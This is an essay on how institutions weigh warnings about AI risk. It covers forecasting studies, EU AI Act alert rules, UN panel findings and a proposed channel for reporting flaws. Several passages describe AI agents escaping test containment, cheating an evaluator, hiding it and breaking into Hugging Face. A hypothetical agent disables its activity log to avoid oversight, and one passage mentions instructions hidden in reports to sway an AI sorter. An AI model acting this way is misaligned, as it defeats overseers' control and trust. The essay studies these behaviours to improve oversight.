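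The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and found nothing like this. One of the best was whether METR, the evaluator in the later dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Learning the answers to several popular talking points, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth and whether the government would require testing before release, would not have shifted the forecast of the median member of either group.

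For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030. If three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the danger, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, and the median sceptic would not change theirs. Sceptics would raise their estimate to 1% if superforecasters as a group became much more worried.

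Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took an expert's change of mind as a sign that new evidence had turned up. Even so, participants gave it much more weight when it came from their own kind of expert. Each group seems to have discounted the other's status, and we can't tell from the study which discount was deserved.

The groups were closer on some other questions. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. They disagreed mainly about how soon the danger would come, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

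An institution may not need the two sides to agree on the probability, because people whose estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred can still agree on many of the cheaper precautions. One sceptic wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity. Even the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12%, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to almost ten million expected deaths. That is far more than enough to justify testing models carefully, though it might not justify halting AI development.

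These estimates are unreliable. The organisers asked twice about whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. Concerned participants' median estimate of an eventual catastrophe, if those disasters happened, was 37% when they had ten minutes to think and 17% when they had an hour. The second figure was lower than their starting estimate. The sample was also tiny, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so less committed people might have converged more.

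### How the near-term questions have turned out

Most of the project's questions run until 2030, but events have already overtaken some of these forecasts.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI be responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems? | 10% | 20% | Almost certainly yes |
| Will AI forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters? | 33% | 19% | Open |
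| Will a developer disable an expensive model after it seeks power, for example by hacking? | 30% | 5% | The hacking has happened, but a shutdown that counts is harder to establish |
| Will the US government require testing before release? | 80% | 10% | Open, since the commitments companies signed in September 2026 are voluntary |

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported that month. The hypothesis was on the project's list, so the proof answered the mathematics question. A panel will make the final decision on whether AI supplied the key pieces, but Alpöge's own account leaves little doubt that it did.

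The sceptics had thought this proof twice as likely as the concerned group had. One question, answered in ten minutes, does not show which group forecasts better. The proof also does almost nothing to settle the main dispute, since the sceptics had never based their case on AI being bad at mathematics. The concerned group had said that their estimate of catastrophe would be 20% with such a proof and about 24% without it. The sceptics' estimates were 0.12% with it and 0.10% without.

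*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI systems in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by a statistically significant margin in three of them. The professionals also led the individual AI models on a more recent leaderboard. Papers that claim AI has caught up are suspect, according to the review, because many of them test models on past events, and information about the outcome can leak into the test.

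### Are these disputes about values?

If the two sides differed only in what they valued, no test could settle their dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) used AI models to look for the source of such disputes in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models broke each guest's argument into premises and marked where an optimist's premises conflicted with a pessimist's. They then picked out the root conflicts, the ones that would remain if the two speakers settled all the others.

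On existential risk, 40% of root conflicts were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether anyone could recover from a failure. In arguments about AI companions, by contrast, guests often disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

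This is encouraging because research can narrow disagreements about causes. But podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and people may not state the values behind their arguments. The models' inferences about these unstated premises add guesswork.

Koçak and colleagues are only partly right that the 2023 collaboration reached the same conclusion. Rosenberg and colleagues also found a deeper difference over what counts as good evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group thought past experience was a poor guide to something so new. This difference may be the main reason that 80 hours of discussion changed so little, and a method that sorts premises into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values has no obvious place for it.

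### How an unknown forecaster can earn weight

A forecaster's record can partly replace reputation if someone scores every forecast, not just the famous successes. Many of today's superforecasters were unknown volunteers when Philip Tetlock recruited them for a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies in the early 2010s. They earned the title by outscoring thousands of other participants.

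The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome across all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025).

Suppose an unknown analyst and a famous one each answer the same ten questions, and eight of the events happen. Lower scores are better. The unknown analyst said 80% every time and scores 0.04 on each of the eight and 0.64 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.16. The famous analyst said 95% every time and scores almost 0 on each of the eight but 0.90 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.18. Both expected all ten events, but the unknown analyst gets the better score for being more honest about the uncertainty. Someone who believes 80%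 also gets the best expected score by saying 80%, so the scoring doesn't reward exaggeration.

Ten questions are far too few to trust a small difference between two forecasters' scores. If the difference averages 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, it takes about 100 independent questions for the average to reach twice its standard error. Both forecasters must also answer the same questions, because scores from easier and harder sets are not directly comparable, as *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) points out. Otherwise, a forecaster could score well by choosing easy questions.

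Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to judge by their scores. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. One forecaster correctly says 1%, and another says it is impossible. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0099 and 0.0100, a difference too small to detect in practice. Over 20 years there is an 82% chance that no disaster happens, in which case the forecaster who called it impossible gets the better score. Other scoring rules penalize a forecast of zero much more severely, but only once a disaster happens.

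A forecast about a catastrophe in 2100 would be scored too late to be useful. A single probability can also hide how little the forecaster knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. An official who hears only "one in six" might take much smaller precautions than one who hears the whole range.

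### The record of AI forecasters

The best evidence on who forecasts AI well comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 specialists and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups gave to AI achievements that later happened.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
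|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Specialists also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there the superforecasters were closer. Specialists predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. People who expect rapid change will seem to be good forecasters in any field that happens to be changing rapidly, much as Denrell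 and Fang's bold forecasters did after a surprise.

The tournament offers little support for trusting any one person, because individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, which is a good reason to include unknown people even before they have a track record.

Other evidence is more favourable to people who follow AI closely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which three quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad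 outcome from advanced AI. The respondents' median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on tests related to AI research, so worrying about AI evidently does not stop people from forecasting its progress well.

Forecasts of AI progress on famous mathematical problems now look too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the institute's August and September 2025 survey of experts on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened about 14 months after the survey. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) shows a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, but it requires that an AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Alpöge guided Claude, so that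 question may stay open for some time.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run extinction risk was close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried can yet cite a better record. Only 38 questions had answers, and many more will by 2030, so a modest relationship could still emerge. Until then, a good record in forecasting AI is a reason to take someone seriously about next year's models, but only a weak reason to accept their view of 2100.

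### Finding a correct minority in one poll

Someone with no track record may still know the answer. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method for finding that answer without knowing who has it. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is *surprisingly popular*, meaning that more people give it than the group predicted.

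When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, 65% of people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. On average, respondents expect 75% to say yes. The method chooses "no", the correct answer, because 35% of respondents say no when the group expected only 25% to.

The method works here because the two camps know different things about each other. People who think the answer is Philadelphia see little reason for anyone to disagree, and might expect 80% to answer Philadelphia. People who know the answer is Harrisburg also know that Philadelphia is the obvious mistake, and might expect 66% to make that mistake. Weighted by the size of each camp, the average prediction is 75%.

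In tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It often agrees with the majority, so it does not simply favour dissenters. It also ignores rank. A poll of American intelligence analysts in October 2002 could have counted a centrifuge engineer's view of Iraq's aluminium tubes without anyone knowing whose it was.

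The method fails when the informed minority does not realise that others are mistaken. If the people who knew about Harrisburg had expected only 30% to say Philadelphia, the average prediction would have been 62.5%. Because 65% actually said Philadelphia, that answer would have been surprisingly popular, and the method would have wrongly chosen it.

A more serious problem for anyone judging warnings is that the method can favor committed cranks. Suppose 10% of a group believe a false conspiracy theory and expect 20% to agree with them, while everyone else expects 5%. The average prediction is 6.5%, which is below the actual 10%, so the theory is surprisingly popular and the method selects it. Prelec and his colleagues assume that people reason sensibly from evidence about a shared world, but this may not be true of a group that recruits its members online. People who learn how the method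 works could also cheat by predicting very little support for their own view.

The method also cannot produce knowledge that nobody in the group has. It should work best when some members have already seen decisive evidence, as two people had in Sunstein and Hastie's example of a doomed product launch. It should do much worse on a question like what AI will be like in 2100. An institution can reasonably treat a surprisingly popular answer as a reason to investigate, but not as proof.

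### When there is no time

All three methods take time, though at different stages.

| Method | Time needed | Too slow for |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | Weeks to several years | A new epidemic, or a damaged spacecraft in orbit |
| Scored forecasts | Months or years to build a record, then minutes to consult it | A first warning from a stranger |
| Surprisingly popular poll | Hours or days | A decision that someone must make in the meeting where the warning comes up |

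If infections double every five days, an eight-week collaboration like the one on AI risk would end with more than 2,000 times as many infections as it began with. But Dean Baker's warning about house prices came four years before they peaked, which left ample time for him and the economists at Harvard to agree on which changes in rents, vacancies and interest rates would prove either side wrong.

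In an emergency, people can do the first three steps and skip the rest. During *Columbia*'s flight, two engineers and two managers could have stated each other's views and looked for a crux. They would almost immediately have identified the condition of the left wing as the crux. If a manager had then had to write down what a picture showing serious damage would mean for the crew, that manager would have struggled to argue against taking one.

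## How public AI bodies receive and weigh warnings

Under the European Union's AI Act, a panel of outside scientists can send the EU's AI regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, a *qualified alert*, which is a reasoned warning about a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. This low standard suits an alert because it only makes the AI Office consider a danger and does not by itself restrict anyone.

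The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows a panel of up to 60 experts, who serve two-year terms and may not work for an AI provider. Any member may start preparing an alert without permission, but only a majority of the whole panel can issue one.

| Step | Support needed on a full panel | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare an alert | 1 member | Nobody |
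| Ask for a hearing with outsiders, whose conclusions must be public | 3 members | The panel's chair |
| Request documents from a company | 20 members, and a rapporteur (the member leading the task) | The AI Office, which must give reasons |
| Issue an alert | 31 members | Nobody, but the AI Office can close it |

The AI Office must process an alert within two weeks, but the two weeks start only when it considers the alert complete, and it can ask for more information at any time. It then either uses its powers to investigate the company or closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert and provides no appeal, whereas engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission get reasons and an appeal.

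Members who want to warn of something the AI Office has not asked about face other obstacles. The Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requested. They cannot request company documents until a rapporteur is appointed. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read those documents, which could leave 57 members voting on evidence they have not seen. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that groups decide badly when only a few members have seen important evidence.

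The regulation also does not provide for minority opinions. If 29 members vote for an alert and 31 against, nobody has to tell the AI Office that almost half the panel saw a danger. The panel could fix this in its rules of procedure, which it must publish. But it can adopt the rules only with the agreement of a secretariat that the AI Office helps to run.

### How many votes an alert should need

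Suppose a model is dangerous in a way that only 12 of the panel's 60 members are equipped to recognise. Each of these specialists votes for an alert with probability 0.9, each of the other 48 does so with probability 0.3, and all vote independently. The average number of yes votes is 12 × 0.9 + 48 × 0.3 = 25.2, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. The alert therefore gets a majority of 31 votes only about 6% of the time, but it gets at least 20 votes, one third of the panel, about 96% of the time.

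Now suppose there is no danger, and every member votes yes with probability 0.25. The number of yes votes averages 15, reaches 20 about 9% of the time, and almost never reaches 31.

| Votes needed for an alert | Chance of an alert if the danger is real | Chance of an alert if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 31 of 60 members | 6% | Almost none |
| 20 of 60 members | 96% | 9% |
| 8 of the 12 specialists | Over 99% | 0.3% |

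The European Commission justifies the majority rule by the consequences an alert could have for a company. An alert can lead to tests of the company's model, demands for documents and requests for changes, and news of it could hurt the company even if the alert is groundless. A majority rule also prevents 20 members who share an outlook from sending so many alerts that the AI Office stops taking them seriously.

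The case for one third is that a needless alert mostly just takes up to two weeks of the AI Office's time, because officials still decide how to respond. Suppose members propose 20 alerts a year, one of which concerns a real danger. With a threshold of one third, the AI Office would almost certainly receive the correct alert, along with fewer than two needless ones a year. With a majority rule, it would receive no needless alerts but would miss the real danger 94% of the time. If the danger is at all serious, the action threshold for a two-week review should be low enough to make one third the better rule.

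Asking the specialists works better than either, because they can recognise the danger. But someone has to decide in advance who the specialists are. The WHO's infection-control group had no experts on airborne transmission, so a vote of its recognised specialists could easily have reached the wrong answer.

Real members also talk to one another. If the 12 specialists persuade the others, raising each one's probability of voting yes from 0.3 to 0.45, the chance of a majority rises from 6% to about 70%. Giving the specialists a good hearing could therefore matter more than the voting rule, though discussion can also spread mistakes.

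Absences also make an alert less likely. The regulation requires a majority of all members, so a member who is too busy to vote has the same effect as one who votes no. If a quarter of the 48 non-specialists did not vote, the chance of an alert would fall from 6% to about 0.2%. The rules of procedure must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. If alerts were decided this way, members who did not respond would count as supporting them.

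The panel could keep the majority rule for alerts but let 20 members send the AI Office a minority statement that includes the vote count and each side's reasons. Officials would then get the information without the whole panel having to endorse it.

### The panel's first six months

The Commission originally expected to rely on these alerts for a year from August 2025, until it gained full powers to investigate, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But applications to join the panel stayed open until mid-September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, so there was nobody to issue an alert for the first ten months of the planned twelve.

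All 60 places on the AI Act scientific panel are now filled, mostly by academics, and the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The European Commission called a special meeting on 9 October to discuss AI models escaping human control, twelve weeks after Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked for every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. At the panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, members discussed their first work on testing models, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

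The Commission's accounts of the panel's work, the latest dated 25 November, mention no qualified alert. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation does not list alerts among the things the panel must publish. An alert about OpenAI would have added little by October, when the AI Office was already investigating, since alerts are most useful for dangers that officials have not noticed.

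An office that receives a correct warning may be unsure whether it has the power to act. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about what the Act covers. Maarten Herbosch, a member of the panel, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in but that companies may not have to report future incidents (Herbosch, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). The Commission could settle much of this by publishing its interpretation of the Act before the next incident.

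### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around limits on their network access and passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page for a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

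Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, announced on 16 July that it had found and contained an intruder. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Jen Easterly, a former head of America's civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) that the agents had taken more than 17,000 actions but caused no serious harm.

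The known warnings from outside OpenAI were general. Researchers had long said that people could lose control of an AI system if it had the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at an AI company. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what models could do. These warnings were good reasons to isolate tests properly and watch them closely, but they did not predict this break-in.

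*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. The agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026). Low status is a poor explanation for why a company overlooks signs in its own systems. An earlier outside alert would have helped only if it had made OpenAI look for those signs.

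### What the UN's scientists concluded

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. On 21 September 2026, the panel's 40 members published their first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, about the Hugging Face break-in. The panel found that the most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It concluded that stopping the agents in this case did not show that people could keep control of more capable ones.

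The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good reason to collect reports in one place.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief blames the model for the company's conduct. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because harmful shortcuts are logical when an agent has a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They think corporate liability is already reason enough to act, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe.

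Both sides accept that OpenAI's security was poor, so they are closer than the article's title suggests. Researchers could test part of their remaining disagreement by giving several models, trained in different ways, the same task in a copy of the flawed environment. If all of them broke out about equally often, better containment would be the main remedy. If some almost never did, training would matter a lot too. OpenAI would be responsible either way, because it chose both the training and the environment.

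### "Some experts" and "others"

The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the panel's job as documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus. For example, the September brief, quoted by Tucker and colleagues, records that some experts think human extinction is plausible, that others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that nobody has a reliable estimate.

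The *International AI Safety Report 2026* belongs to a separate series of reviews that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first full edition, in January 2025, gave a finer breakdown of expert opinion on loss of control. Some experts considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it had a modest probability but deserved attention because the harm would be so great. People who hold the third view can support precautions without expecting a disaster.

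Neither passage states how many experts hold each view or what they specialise in. The public version of the American intelligence estimate on Iraq had the same problem when it referred to "some specialists". The lack of a reliable estimate is a good reason not to publish a single number, but a weak reason to withhold the range of estimates. The UN panel could ask its 40 members for private estimates and publish the range, along with each side's best argument and the evidence that would change their minds.

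These three bodies are also not fully independent. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the safety report and sits on the EU panel. Some overlap is inevitable in a small field, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among bodies with separate members would be.

Several members of the UN panel have also warned against apocalyptic language about AI. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (AFP, in New Vision, 2026) describes a public event where a journalist asked about warnings from former AI company staff. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had said developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that "someone else can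 also shout very loudly".

A warning's truth doesn't depend on how frightening it is. But Coxon's remark gives an official little to evaluate, because it reports what developers believe and not why. Barral's job gives her inside knowledge of advanced AI, but also an interest in how the public sees it. The EU panel avoids that conflict of interest by excluding company staff, but this also excludes some of the people who know the newest models best.

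### Auditors and a weekly council in the United States

In the United States, AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in September 2026. Koch and two co-authors object that companies which police themselves will share only what suits them. Outside auditors are one way to find what the companies leave out.

Auditors can see inside a company, so they could catch the kind of evidence OpenAI missed before the break-in. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it. The auditor should therefore be able to take a serious finding straight to a government official, and the company should have to explain publicly why it changed auditors. Auditors would also be well suited to receive outsiders' reports about a particular model, if they had a duty to read them.

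Easterly, in the Oman Observer, proposes a weekly council where AI companies and senior security officials would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most dangerous plausible explanation, with the evidence for and against it. The assessment would go to one White House official with the power to order more tests. Naming one person who must decide would avoid the problem the IMF had, where nobody knew who was responsible for following up Rajan's warning. The proposal's weakness is that the council's members would be people who already have access, so a researcher outside it would need one of them to pass on a warning.

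### A report from someone nobody knows

Outsiders have a similar problem in Europe. The regulation lets them submit evidence to the scientific panel only at a hearing that the panel chooses to hold. Members' names and CVs are public, so anyone can write to a member and hope that the member prepares an alert, but this favours people who already know a member. Anyone can also use the AI Office's online tool, but it is meant for reporting suspected breaches of the law.

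Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that the practice of reporting flaws is far less developed for AI than for ordinary software. They propose a standard report form, company programmes that accept more than security bugs, and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. They also want a way to share each report with everyone it affects, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on other companies' models too.

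A public body could build on those proposals with the following procedure. The time limits are suggestions, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Time limit | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 2 working days | Borrowed from the State Department's Dissent Channel |
| First reading without names | 1 week | Tested in peer review, but not on safety warnings |
| Cheap replication | 2 weeks | Borrowed from software security |
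| Crux agreed with the developer | 2 weeks | Untested between regulators and companies, though rival researchers have done it |
| Written reasons | 1 week | Borrowed from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Later check of the outcome | 1 year | Untested for warnings like these, though weather services do it for forecasts |

Suppose an unknown graduate student finds that a popular coding agent sometimes switches off its own activity log when it is about to miss a deadline. It does this in 14 of 200 runs with a deadline and in none of 200 runs without one. The student submits the results, the exact model version and a script that repeats the test.

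Within two days, the student gets a reference number, the name of the official responsible and a date for the next reply, none of which *Columbia*'s engineers had. The form also asks whether serious harm could happen before the normal deadlines. If the student answers yes, an official reads the report that day.

A clerk then removes the student's name, university and country, and two readers judge the evidence separately. The experiment with the finance paper suggests that this removes much of the disadvantage of being unknown. Anonymity works less well when readers can recognise the author from material already online, or when the claim depends on the author's access to a company. The student declares any financial interest in a sealed note, which the readers open only after scoring the evidence.

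Next, an official runs the script. If the agent switches off its log in 7% of runs, there is a 23% chance that it will leave the log on in all of the first 20, so a short test could wrongly clear it. With 100 runs, that chance is below 0.1%. If the agent still never switches off its log, the student probably made a mistake or the developer has changed the model, which is why the exact model version matters.

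The official contacts the developer only after the result has held up, so that groundless reports don't waste the company's time. Suppose the developer replies that the agent was only closing programs to save time, while the student thinks it was avoiding oversight. They can agree to test whether the agent still switches off the log when doing so saves no time and the agent has been able to verify that. The developer will treat the behaviour as a safety flaw if it continues, and the student will accept the ordinary explanation if it stops. Companies have more legal help than students do, and some will stall, so the official chooses the test if the two sides haven't agreed on one after two weeks.

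The body then sends both sides a page explaining what it found, what it decided and what new evidence would reopen the case. The student can appeal once, to someone who took no part in the decision. If the flaw is real, the body also alerts other developers whose agents may have it, and publishes the page once they have had time to fix the flaw.

A year later, another official checks whether the behaviour appeared in real use and whether the decision still looks right. The official also has to check a sample of rejected reports, because accepted reports can only show how often the body acted needlessly. The body needs the sample to estimate how often it missed a real problem and how often reports from strangers are correct.

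### Too many reports

A channel open to strangers will attract many bad reports, and AI makes these quick to write. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of the security reports the project had received that year were genuine. He estimated that a fifth were worthless AI-generated text. The curl project stopped paying for reports in early 2026 to remove one incentive for sending bad ones.

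Banning AI-written reports would be a mistake, because AI can also find real flaws. In 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, credited a researcher's list of issues, found with AI tools, with leading to dozens of fixes in curl. Asking for a script that anyone can run is fairer than a ban, since it tests the claim however the report is written.

Suppose a public body receives 1,000 reports a month, 20 of them correct, and its staff can read 200. If they choose at random, they will read about four of the correct ones. Now suppose a computer first runs each report's script in a sealed environment, and this check passes 90% of the correct reports and 10% of the others. The staff can read all 116 reports that pass, 18 of which are correct. In the remaining time, they could read 50 of the rejected reports each month. At these rates they would find about one missed warning a year. If they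 found many more, they would know the check was too strict.

An AI model could help sort the reports, but a sender can hide instructions in a report telling the model to rate it highly. A public body should also avoid using a company's model to judge complaints about that company. AI is safer for grouping duplicates and checking that a report is complete than for deciding which warnings to reject.

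Some senders will act in bad faith. A rival could invent a flaw, an investor could bet against a company's shares before reporting one, and an attacker could send reports to learn which weaknesses remain unfixed. Replication catches invented flaws, and the sealed note gives the body grounds to penalise someone who lied about a financial interest. Officials should never tell one sender about an unfixed flaw that another reported. They should punish fabrication but not honest error, or careful people with uncertain evidence will stop sending warnings.

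The body could first read reports from senders whose earlier findings held up, as long as it reserves some places for newcomers. It also needs to reserve time for warnings that no script can demonstrate. Rajan could not have attached a program that reproduced a banking crisis, and someone who thinks a company's training method will make its next model deceptive may have only an argument and some indirect evidence. For such warnings, the first reader should look for a mechanism, an indicator to watch and a range of dates, then ask the sender for whichever is missing.
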